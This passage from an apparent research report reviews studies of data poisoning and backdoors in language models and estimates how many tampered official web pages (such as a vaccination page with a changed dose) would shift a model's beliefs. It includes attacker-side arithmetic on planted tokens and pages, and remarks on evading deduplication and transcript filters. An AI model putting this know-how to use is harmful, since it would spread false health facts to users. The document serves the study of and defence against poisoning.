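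The British research also tested models on the portal's contents. They cited its statistics correctly in only 5 of 195 queries, Computer Weekly's *Why the UK must lead on data to unlock AI’s full potential* reports. The share of the portal's pages in the training data could be higher than this 3 per cent. A data portal consists largely of short descriptions with links to files, so a model could have trained on thousands of its pages without training on many statistics. It could also have trained on a figure once and still be unable to reproduce it.

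Most of the data needed to measure how often official pages enter training datasets is already public. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides page statistics by domain for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with the addresses of the pages kept in the training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. A researcher with a reliable list of official domains could calculate an inclusion rate by dividing the number of official pages in a dataset by the number in the crawls it was built from. Dodge and colleagues have already counted the .mil pages in C4, so calculating the rate for .mil requires only the number of .mil pages in the April 2019 crawl. Comparing that rate with the rate for other sites would show whether .mil pages were more or less likely than average to be kept.

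For the capture step, Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) describes a table with one row for each website in each crawl, recording how many pages the crawler fetched and whether the site blocked it. Comparing official sites with others of similar size would show which agencies the crawler covers well. The comparison would not show what share of an agency's pages the crawler has saved, because Common Crawl has no complete count of the pages on most sites.

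These rates would describe untampered pages, but they are probably close enough for a page with a small edit. To test that, a researcher could take saved copies of official pages, change one fact in each and run both versions through a published pipeline. Graf and colleagues have released their code, and the experiment would not touch a live site. It could also replace the assumed value for extraction and the borrowed value for filtering with measurements. The timing value of 0.5 would remain a guess, because it depends on how long a false statement stays on an official page before someone corrects it, and the recorded incidents are mostly conspicuous ones that people found quickly.

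## Estimating how much changed text it takes to alter a model

A changed vaccination page that reaches a dataset is one document among billions, so it may have no noticeable effect on the model. To find out how much text an attacker would need, researchers plant known amounts in a dataset, train models on it from scratch and test them. They usually express the amount as a poison rate, the fraction of training tokens that come from planted text. Training is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small by commercial standards. The largest has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns).

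### Poison that outlasts post-training

Planted text matters to users only if its effect survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test this. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned. They then post-trained the models on unpoisoned data.

The team wrote the planted documents as chats between a user and an assistant, and tested four attacks in separate models:

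- **Gibberish.** A trigger in the prompt makes the model produce nonsense. After post-training, poisoned models did this for up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger and behaved normally without it.
- **Prompt theft.** A trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private information. This attack also persisted, and it worked better on larger models.
- **Disabling safety training.** A trigger is supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. Post-training removed this effect. The trigger often made the models incoherent, but they were no less safe than unpoisoned ones.
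- **Belief manipulation.** There is no trigger. The team planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and wrong answers in 50 factual ones. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, including on questions that were not in the planted text.

The team tested only the gibberish attack at lower rates, and it still worked clearly at 0.001 per cent, so the study gives no minimum rate for changing beliefs. But a single belief probably needed less than 0.1 per cent. The number of models the team planned to release implies that all 100 comparisons shared one set of models. If so, each claim had about a million tokens, or 0.001 per cent of the training text.

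Zhang and colleagues argued that a real attacker could poison 0.1 per cent of a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that someone could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the dataset for an earlier OLMo model, so those edits alone could poison up to 0.27 per cent of that dataset. The feasibility of such an attack can depend on how much weight developers give the source. In Olmo 3's mix, Wikipedia's share is about 0.04 per cent, so the same edits would come to less than 0.003 per cent.

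### 250 documents for a simple backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, that an attacker needs about the same number of planted documents for the larger models they tested as for the smaller ones, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models were therefore not harder to poison, although they train on more text. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each had 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through it. The team ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

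The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

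The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000. That was 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent of the dataset for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. It continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using examples in which a trigger switched the text from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned (further trained) a finished chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

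However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team also didn't post-train its poisoned pretrained models, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would affect a finished assistant.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was a partner in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". There are good reasons not to apply the number to beliefs. Unlike a trigger, a false vaccination schedule has to compete with accurate text, and a larger crawl contains more accurate text. Gibberish is also easy to learn because any nonsense will do, while a model with a changed belief has to give the same wrong answer to questions worded in many ways.

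### Behaviours that need more documents

The number of documents needed varies even among backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes an attempt to make a software agent run a harmful command when it meets a trigger. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained it on clean data. They planted 2,500 documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, but the agent produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The difference in total text was much smaller, at roughly 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. The harder behaviour, which also had to survive post-training, evidently needed far more planted text.

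*SilentCall* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, as in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, though the number needed was several times higher. In 161 runs on one model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Backdoors commonly worked at around 1,000 examples.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples seem to help the model associate the unusual response with the trigger. Diluting poisoned data is therefore an unreliable defence against backdoors. Because this mechanism depends on a trigger, it gives no reason to expect accurate vaccination pages to strengthen the effect of a false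 one.

In the agent experiments, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate for the largest model was 92.7 per cent with the documents and 3.2 per cent with the conversations. Official pages consist largely of plain statements, and a filter that searches for planted chat transcripts would miss a false statement among them.

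### Shifting a preference without a trigger

Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation at lower poison rates than Zhang and colleagues had. They chose three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short questions and answers that favoured the first company in each pair. Typical answers praised the comfort of Citroën's cars or the mild side effects of Pfizer's vaccine. They planted 40 of these exchanges for each pair, repeating them until they reached the chosen poison rate.

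The team trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. For the largest model:

1.3 billion × 40 = 52 billion training tokens

52 billion × 0.001% = 520,000 planted tokens

The team tested each model by giving it new questions and comparing the probabilities of two answers that were identical except that the names were swapped. A score of 50 per cent means no overall preference. The largest model scored 52.5 per cent without poison and 63.7 per cent with it, a shift of 11.2 points. After instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, the shift was only 2.3 points. The table gives the shifts for all five model sizes at a poison rate of 0.001 per cent.

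| Parameters | Planted tokens | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Planting 100 times as much poisoned text raised the largest model's shift from 11.2 to 19.0 points before tuning, but only from 2.3 to 2.6 points after tuning.

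The shifts after tuning are also small enough for noise to matter. The team used 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, or 60 in all, so 2.3 points amounts to one or two answers switching from one rival to the other. But the shift was positive for all 15 combinations of model size and poison rate in this experiment, so some of the effect is probably real.

### Fading after instruction tuning

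Larger models lost more of the planted preference during tuning. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the largest about 14 per cent. At 0.001 per cent, the smallest kept about 60 per cent and the largest about 20 per cent.

Graf and colleagues did not test why this happens. Larger models may learn more from each tuning example, so the same tuning changes them more. The planted text may also have been too narrow. The 40 exchanges were roughly 50 tokens each, so each had to be repeated about 260 times to reach 520,000 tokens. A larger model can memorise more of the exact wording, and it may learn the preference mainly as part of that wording. Tuning then teaches it to answer in a different format and style.

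Results for other formats offer some support for the second explanation. When the team removed the speaker labels, leaving plain text, at the 0.1 per cent rate the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 points, effectively nothing, after tuning. Of the formats tested, plain text is closest to the prose on an official page.

In the agent study, however, the backdoor with the more natural trigger survived post-training better in larger models. Its success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones were more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on belief manipulation.

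Part of the conflict may come from the difference between backdoors and beliefs. Ordinary post-training never includes the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. It does include many ordinary questions, and the model may learn from them to give more balanced comparisons. The agent study also used hundreds of thousands of varied documents, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 exchanges. The evidence that planted beliefs fade comes from three pairs of rivals, one kind of post-training and models no larger than 1.3 billion parameters, so it is too early to conclude that large commercial models lose them.

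### A fixed number or a fixed share

Olmo 3's pretraining mix is more than 100 times the size of the 52-billion-token dataset. If an attacker needs a fixed number of planted tokens, 520,000 would have a similar effect on models trained on either dataset, but if the attacker needs a fixed share, the larger dataset would require more than 100 times as many. Two theoretical papers from September 2026 are relevant to whether the number or the share matters, but neither settles the question.

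Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. They did not study whether a planted behaviour takes hold. In their training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly Δ falls as ε is reduced. Cutting ε to a hundredth of its value cuts Δ to a hundredth if a is 1, but only to a tenth if a is 0.5.

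To explain the exponent, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler model that learns many separate features, each from its own examples. Suppose there are a million features and the poison rate is 0.001 per cent. With 2 million training examples, each feature has about two, and the 20 poisoned examples fall on about 20 features. Those features have too little clean data to outweigh the poison, so they are badly wrong, while the others are unaffected. With 2 trillion examples, each feature has about 2 million, of which about 20 are poisoned, so every feature is very slightly wrong.

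The two cases have different exponents:

- Scarce data for each feature: a = q ÷ (q + 2)
- Ample data for each feature: a = 2 − 2 ÷ q

A higher value of q means extreme examples are rarer in the clean data. It matters because the simplified learner limits the influence of extreme examples. A loose limit preserves rare but informative examples but also lets each poisoned one do more harm. The formulas assume the learner uses the best limit for the poison rate. With q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data is scarce and 1 when it is ample, so small amounts of poison do relatively more harm when data is scarce.

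This suggests that the number of false copies an attacker needs depends on how many true copies the crawl contains, though Halder and colleagues do not derive such a rule. A small agency's grant deadline may appear on only a handful of pages however large the crawl is, so a fixed number of false copies might be enough to outweigh the true ones. Accurate measles vaccination schedules multiply as the crawl grows, so an attacker would need to add false copies in proportion. The exact results apply only to the simplified model, and Halder and colleagues present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

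The other theory deals with backdoors directly. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a simple classifier and calculated how strong a trigger must be to work at a given poison fraction. With π for the fraction and α for the trigger's strength, they found:

- If the model's features are fixed in advance: α ∝ π^(−1/2)
- If the model learns its features from the data: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

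Reducing the poison fraction by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 100 times stronger in a model with fixed features, but only 10 times stronger in one that learns its features. Modern language models learn their features, which may help explain why so little poison is enough. But under both formulas, a trigger of a given strength still requires poisoning a fixed share of the data, so the theory doesn't derive the finding of a near-constant number, though it makes that finding less surprising. The theory also doesn't cover beliefs planted without a trigger.

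The results for rival brands allow a rough check on how the amount of planted text affects a model's beliefs. At a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points before tuning. The 709-million-parameter model trained on a similar number, 284,000, at a tenth of that rate, and shifted by 11.1 points. The shifts differed more in a second comparison, where the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 points with 520,000, again at a tenth of the rate.

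In these models, the number of planted tokens predicted the shift better than their share of the training data did, although dilution may have had some effect. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would hide part of that effect. The rest of the training data did little to counter the planted opinions, since models trained without poison had almost no preference between the rivals. Much more text would contradict an incorrect vaccine dose, so the share could matter more in that case.

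### Planted text that omits the claim

All these experiments planted text that stated or demonstrated the target behaviour, so a developer who knew what to look for could search the dataset for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues showed that such a search can fail. Their method, indirect data poisoning, keeps the target behaviour out of the training data. They chose a secret prompt and response, then used optimisation to produce other text that would train a model to answer the prompt with that response.

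Less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens was enough, and the models' scores on standard tests did not fall. The researchers present the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained a model on their data. The probability that a model would give the secret response by chance is below 10⁻⁵⁵.

An attacker could also use the technique, but it suits official websites less well than a plain false statement does. The experiments planted arbitrary sequences and did not try to change what a model asserts about the world. An intruder would also have to publish specially optimised text on an agency's site, and a false sentence would be much simpler to write. The result means that a developer who can't find a false claim in the training data can't rule out that someone planted it.

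### From tokens to pages

Someone who controls official pages needs to know how many pages a given number of tokens represents. The calculation is:

N = (ε × T) ÷ (L × r)

N is the number of distinct pages, ε is the poison rate, T is the total number of training tokens, L is the number of planted tokens on each page, and r is the number of times the developer uses each page. The US military's pages in C4 averaged 580 tokens, which is a reasonable length for a short official page. If each page is entirely planted text and the developer uses it once, 520,000 planted tokens would take about 900 pages.

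Repetition reduces that number. In the Olmo 3 example, the best 5 per cent of documents appear seven times, so about 130 distinct pages would supply the same 520,000 tokens. The number would be about 150 at the six passes that the Common Pile team gave Regulations.gov, and about 3,600 at the quarter of a pass that it gave GovInfo.

The table shows how much the estimate also depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the dataset. Both columns are for a dataset the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

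| | Fixed number | Fixed share of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tokens | 520,000 | 59 million |
| Distinct pages, each used once | 900 | 102,000 |
| Distinct pages, each used seven times | 130 | 14,500 |

Spammers have put hundreds of pages on a single CDC subdomain, so one hijacked subdomain could plausibly hold the smaller totals. Reaching 102,000 pages would probably take a much larger operation or the cooperation of the institutions. An attacker would also have to change more pages than the table lists, because many would never reach the dataset and only pages that score very well would appear seven times.

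These totals are based on the amount of text that shifted one small model's preference by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after, so none of them is a threshold for success. They also assume that a model learns as much from an official page as from any other text of the same length.

Seven copies of one page may teach a model less than seven different pages. The brand experiments show that heavy repetition can shift a pretrained model, but none of these studies directly compared repeated pages with varied ones. If an attacker pastes the same text on 900 pages, deduplication may remove most of the copies. Repetition by the developer avoids this problem for the attacker, because the developer repeats the best documents after deduplication.

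Small edits to real pages add very little planted text. If someone changes one dose in a vaccination schedule, the false statement might be 25 tokens long. Seven copies make 175 tokens, about 1/3,000 of 520,000 tokens, and the dataset would still contain the accurate schedules from other sites. If a fact appears on only one official page, there are no accurate copies elsewhere to counter the edit, but a model may not learn a fact that appears so rarely in its training data.

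## Testing whether models believe official sources more

A model with a source preference accepts a claim more readily because of who supposedly made it. If models prefer official sources, an attacker who controls official pages would need fewer pages than the counts above suggest. The preference could take effect during training, when the model learns the claim, or afterwards, when the claim appears in a prompt, and the evidence is much stronger for prompts.

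### Learning which label to trust

The clearest evidence that a preference can form during training comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who call the effect implicit meta-learning. The model learns how much to learn from each kind of statement, although nobody programmed it to do so. Their main experiment gave further training to Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using facts about 4,000 famous people:

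1. The team wrote questions and answers about these people but replaced their names with random aliases. Cleopatra might appear only as "xyz".
2. It wrote short definitions linking aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of six characters.
3. In the first stage of training, the model saw the definitions and the questions as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, so if one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted.
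4. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new people with new aliases. There were no questions, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was worth learning.
5. The team then asked questions about the new aliases. All the new definitions were in fact correct, whichever tag they had.

The model answered more questions correctly about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It disappeared when the tags were unrelated to accuracy in the first stage. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers.

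*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a similar result from a separate group in 2023. It suggests that the model infers a source's reliability from how well its statements fit the rest of the training data. By that logic, a model could come to trust a health agency whose pages usually agree with medical textbooks, and would then be more likely to believe a false dose on one of those pages.

However, when the team asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one. The team couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages. Still, the first result could mean that the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. If models discount spam sites but don't give ministries extra weight, a ministry's page would have no advantage over a charity's.

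Each training example shifts the model's parameters slightly in some direction. The team's best guess is that learning a definition with the reliable tag also improved the model's answers because it shifted the parameters in a direction closer to the one produced by the matching questions. The team measured this alignment after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, but could not establish what causes it.

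The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened when the model processed more examples per update, which may matter because pretraining uses very large batches. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also reproduced a weak version of the effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. All the text was artificial, and they leave tests on real training data to future work.

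### Training with the page's address in view

In ordinary pretraining, a model rarely gets a label as clear as those tags, because developers usually discard the page's address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 per cent of training. The model had to predict only the text. For the last 10 per cent, they left the domain names out so that the finished model would work without them.

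A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 per cent after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so including the addresses reduced the data needed by a third.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports a similar benefit, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. The team gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters the full address of 90 per cent of its documents throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, it matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without examples in the prompts, the two models' final scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The team also tried removing the addresses for the last tenth of training, as Gao's team had, and found no gain. They used different data and testing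 software from Gao's team, which may explain why the results differ.

Two of the studies tested which part of the address helps. The table combines results from Gao and colleagues and from *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). The groups used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Text placed before each document | Gao's team (ten tests) | Fan and Hashemi's team (nine tests) |
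|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 | not tested |
| Path only (the part after the domain) | not tested | 46.9 |
| "https://" only | not tested | 46.6 |
| Domain name replaced by a random string | 56.7 | not tested |
| Topic label written by a language model | 56.6 | 47.3 |

The ending of the address, which would mark a page as governmental, gave only about half the benefit of the domain name. Random strings worked as well as real names, so the model needed only to identify which documents came from the same place, not whether an address belonged to a ministry or a newspaper.

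Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, a form of source preference. Or it may organise what it learns more neatly, without distinguishing good sources from bad ones. Evidence from quality labels is mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi labelled each page with its FineWeb-Edu score, rounded to a whole number, and saw no improvement. *Beyond URLs* reports a gain from a finer-grained version of the same score.

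The finished model associates web addresses with kinds of text. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before questions from a common-sense test, their model answered 60.9 per cent correctly. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The model may associate the trivia site with more accurate text, or only with text that looks like quiz answers.

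These experiments show that a model can use a web address during pretraining, which is a precondition for trusting official addresses. They are not evidence of that trust, because none of them planted a claim and checked whether the model believed it.

### False claims with famous institutions attached

Slocum and colleagues directly tested models' beliefs in October 2025, using false claims that ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer rejecting a contract, to the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they started with a set of generated articles, reports and textbook passages that supported it, then had a language model make small revisions to the documents.

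Belief stayed about the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. It was somewhat lower on some tests when everyday words replaced the technical language, especially on a test that confronted the model with highly technical text. This result is hard to interpret because the model may have found that test's vocabulary less familiar. The rewriting also tended to make the documents more generic, so the loss of technical terms may not have caused the drop.

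If technical language makes models more likely to believe a text, an agency's technical reports would benefit more than its plain-English guides. But quality filters seem to favour the guides, so the pages most likely to enter a dataset might not be the most persuasive.

Other revisions had much larger effects than changing who appeared to be making the claim. Belief rose substantially when the team made the documents more consistent with the false story and had them state it more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had a much smaller effect.

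### Why the learning experiments disagree

Model size doesn't explain why the random tags had an effect and the famous institutions didn't. Implicit meta-learning is stronger in larger models, and Slocum and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters, 25 times as many as Pythia-2.8B. They trained on small batches of eight documents, which should also have strengthened the effect.

The tags' track record is a better explanation. In the first stage of the tag experiment, the model could learn that one tag went with definitions that fitted and the other with definitions that didn't. It couldn't learn a similar difference between institutions from the documents about false claims, because every institution in them supported the same claim. A preference for famous institutions would have had to come from the model's original pretraining.

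The position of the label may also matter. The tag came at the start of each definition, as the address does in address-conditioned training. Slocum and colleagues put the same marker at the start of every document and left the institutions' names in the body, so the model could learn nothing from the most prominent label.

The number of documents could also have hidden a preference. The team used 40,000 documents for each claim, though 2,000 to 10,000 were usually enough for the model to believe it. A famous name might help when a claim appears 1,000 times but make no visible difference at 40,000. And because the documents were consistent with one another, the experiment didn't test which source the model would believe when two disagreed. A planted vaccine dose, by contrast, would appear in few documents and be contradicted by many others.

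The experiments suggest that a model can learn to trust a label if it's easy to see and has a consistent record. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reliably provide either. The test of famous institutions is the closest to real web text, and it gives no reason to think models learn more from official pages than from others. But it doesn't rule out an advantage for official pages at low doses or where sources conflict.

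### Conflicting claims in a prompt

The preference for official sources is easy to measure when a model reads claims in its prompt, because the source's name is usually beside the claim. Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about 373 invented people, places, products and other things. Each pair was presented as two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two tables' answers. The sources were also invented, so that what a model had learned about a particular newspaper or ministry could not affect the result.

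The team's measure compares the model's answer with and without the sources:

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when the tables have no sources. The team then attributes A's table to a civil registry and B's to a social media user, and the probability rises to 0.62. The source preference is the difference, 12 percentage points in favour of the registry. The team averaged this difference over all the pairs, and showed each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

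All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Eleven of them preferred claims from either kind of institution (governments or newspapers) to claims from either kind of individual (named people or social media users). Overall, governments ranked first, newspapers second and individuals last. When the models could also reply that the question had no answer, 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking.

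But repetition outweighed the ranking. When the team showed the social media user's table twice and the government's once, all the models switched to the social media claim. The second copy moved the measure by 30 points on average, although it came from the same user and added no evidence. Two copies from two different users moved it by 34 points. When the team showed a single copy with both users named above it, the measure moved only 6 points and the models still favored the government's claim. The models responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

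A model would therefore tend to favor a false dose on an official page over the correct dose on one ordinary page in the same prompt, but it might favor the correct dose if several pages repeated it. Repetition could also lead a model to reject a correct official page if a search tool returned several copies of a false claim.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, further training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 78 per cent in conflicts between governments and social media users. The same treatment raised the model's preference for government sources from 3.4 points to 9.1. The stronger preference helps if the government page is accurate, but it makes a tampered page more persuasive.

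In this deliberately simple setting, the models answered without reasoning step by step, and both facts in each pair were equally plausible. Models have already learned roughly what a vaccination schedule looks like, so they might reject an implausible dose whatever its source. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) also examines how the effect of a source label can reverse depending on the statement's content, so a ranking based on nationalities and budgets may not hold for every subject.

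Models also respond to other signs of reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models followed a source's answers more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. They were particularly influenced by claims presented as the official output of a lookup tool. If an altered agency page reached a model through such a tool, the model might trust the page more because of both the agency's name and the tool's, though the study did not test this combination.

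Models are worse at ignoring bad sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with advice from a predictor. The prompt described the predictor as right 25 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among four options, but both models still moved substantially towards its answer. They did so even when its stated accuracy was zero. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models resist untrustworthy sources, found that larger models and more reasoning helped, but every model was far from perfect. An attacker who can't get onto an official site may therefore still mislead a model through an ordinary one.

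### Agents that choose between sources

An agent, meaning a model that searches and acts for a user, often decides which pages the user sees. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news outlets, academic publications and online shops. When items with the same content appeared under different sources' names, several models consistently favoured some sources. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences.

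The team then used real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

These preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 per cent of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in 19 per cent when they were about computer vision. A health agency's name might likewise add far more credibility to a false claim about vaccines than to one about tax.

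Khan and colleagues did not establish where the preferences come from. They counted how often outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Post-training probably plays a part, because two models built on the same pretrained model but post-trained differently had markedly different preferences. The team also found that models treated similar-looking versions of a source's name alike, and warned that impersonators could exploit this. Spam sites that pose as .gov sites might also benefit.

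Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied agents that ran their own web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. Using 4,822 requests and 12 models, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas.

The preference was often strong enough to outweigh quality. The team looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. The agent chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one, 2 per cent when the sites were reversed, and 19 per cent when both items came from neutral sites. These figures are medians across models and subjects.

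To check that the site's name was responsible, Song and colleagues kept each item's text the same and swapped only the source information. Agents selected the same academic paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a favoured site's name, and the same product 19 to 65 points more often.

They also showed how training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three models on 5,000 comparisons between a better and a worse product. One shop's name appeared with the better product in 80 per cent of the comparisons. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time when the two products were equally good. When the name appeared with the better product half the time, the models showed no preference.

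This experiment resembles the one with reliable and unreliable tags, but it used the kind of comparisons common in post-training. If the people or models who rate an assistant's answers tend to prefer those based on official pages, the assistant could learn to favour official pages in the same way. No one seems to have tested this.

Neither agent study tested government sites as a category, and both measured which sources a model selects, not whether it believes them. An agent that picks an official page might still detect that a dose listed there is wrong. But if it passes the page on to a user, the false dose reaches that user whether or not the model believed it.

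### The effect on a tampered page

If someone changes a dose on an agency's vaccination page, models' preference for official sources matters most while the altered page is live and models can retrieve it. The agency's name is then visible, and a model is likely to favour the agency's page over a single ordinary page.

Once a crawler has copied a page into a training dataset, the agency's name probably adds little to the page's influence on a model. If the developer has removed the web address and the text doesn't name the agency, the model can't distinguish the page from the same text on a charity's site. If the text does name the agency, the test with famous institutions suggests the name has little or no effect. The pages' official status is therefore not a good reason to reduce the earlier estimate of about 900 planted pages.

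That could change if a developer adopted address-conditioned training, which would make the official label visible to the model. It could also change because other sites often quote official pages, so a false official claim may be copied elsewhere. The extra copies could matter more than the agency's name, both in training and in a prompt.

### An experiment with identical text

Researchers could settle much of the uncertainty by planting identical text under official and ordinary web addresses and training models from scratch. They could plant the text in a private copy of a public dataset, so they wouldn't need to alter a live site.

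The planted claims should concern invented things, such as the year a fictional clinic opened, so that no accurate versions exist elsewhere. In one training run, half the claims would appear under official domains and half under ordinary ones, and a second run would swap them. Each claim would serve as its own control, because its wording and number of copies would be the same in both runs. The ordinary domains should match the official ones in subject and style, for example by pairing health agencies with medical charities. Using at least 20 domains of each kind would keep one unusual site from determining the result.

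The researchers would repeat this pair of runs with three address formats:

- **No address.** The official and ordinary versions are the same text, so any difference between them is chance. This shows how much noise to expect.
- **Readable addresses.** A difference here that exceeds the noise would show that official addresses make claims more believable, or less.
- **Random strings in place of addresses.** The model can still learn each site's record but can't recognise a word such as "gov". If the advantage disappears, it came from the wording of the address, which a hijacked subdomain or a lookalike site could share.

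Varying the number of copies of each claim, say from 10 to 1,000, would show how much an official address is worth. The results could be fitted to:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b ln n + cs

Here p is the probability the model gives to the planted answer over an alternative, n is the number of copies, and s is 1 for an official address and 0 for an ordinary one. The fit gives a, b and c. One official copy has the same effect as k ordinary copies, where k = e^(c/b). If b were 0.5 and c were 0.35, k would be about 2, and an attacker would need about 450 official pages instead of 900 ordinary ones.

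Two further sets of claims would fill gaps in the existing studies. In the first, official and ordinary sites would give different answers to the same question. In the second, the text would name the publisher but omit the address, to test whether the name matters without it. The researchers should leave addresses out of the test questions and ask them both before and after instruction tuning, since planted preferences can fade during tuning.

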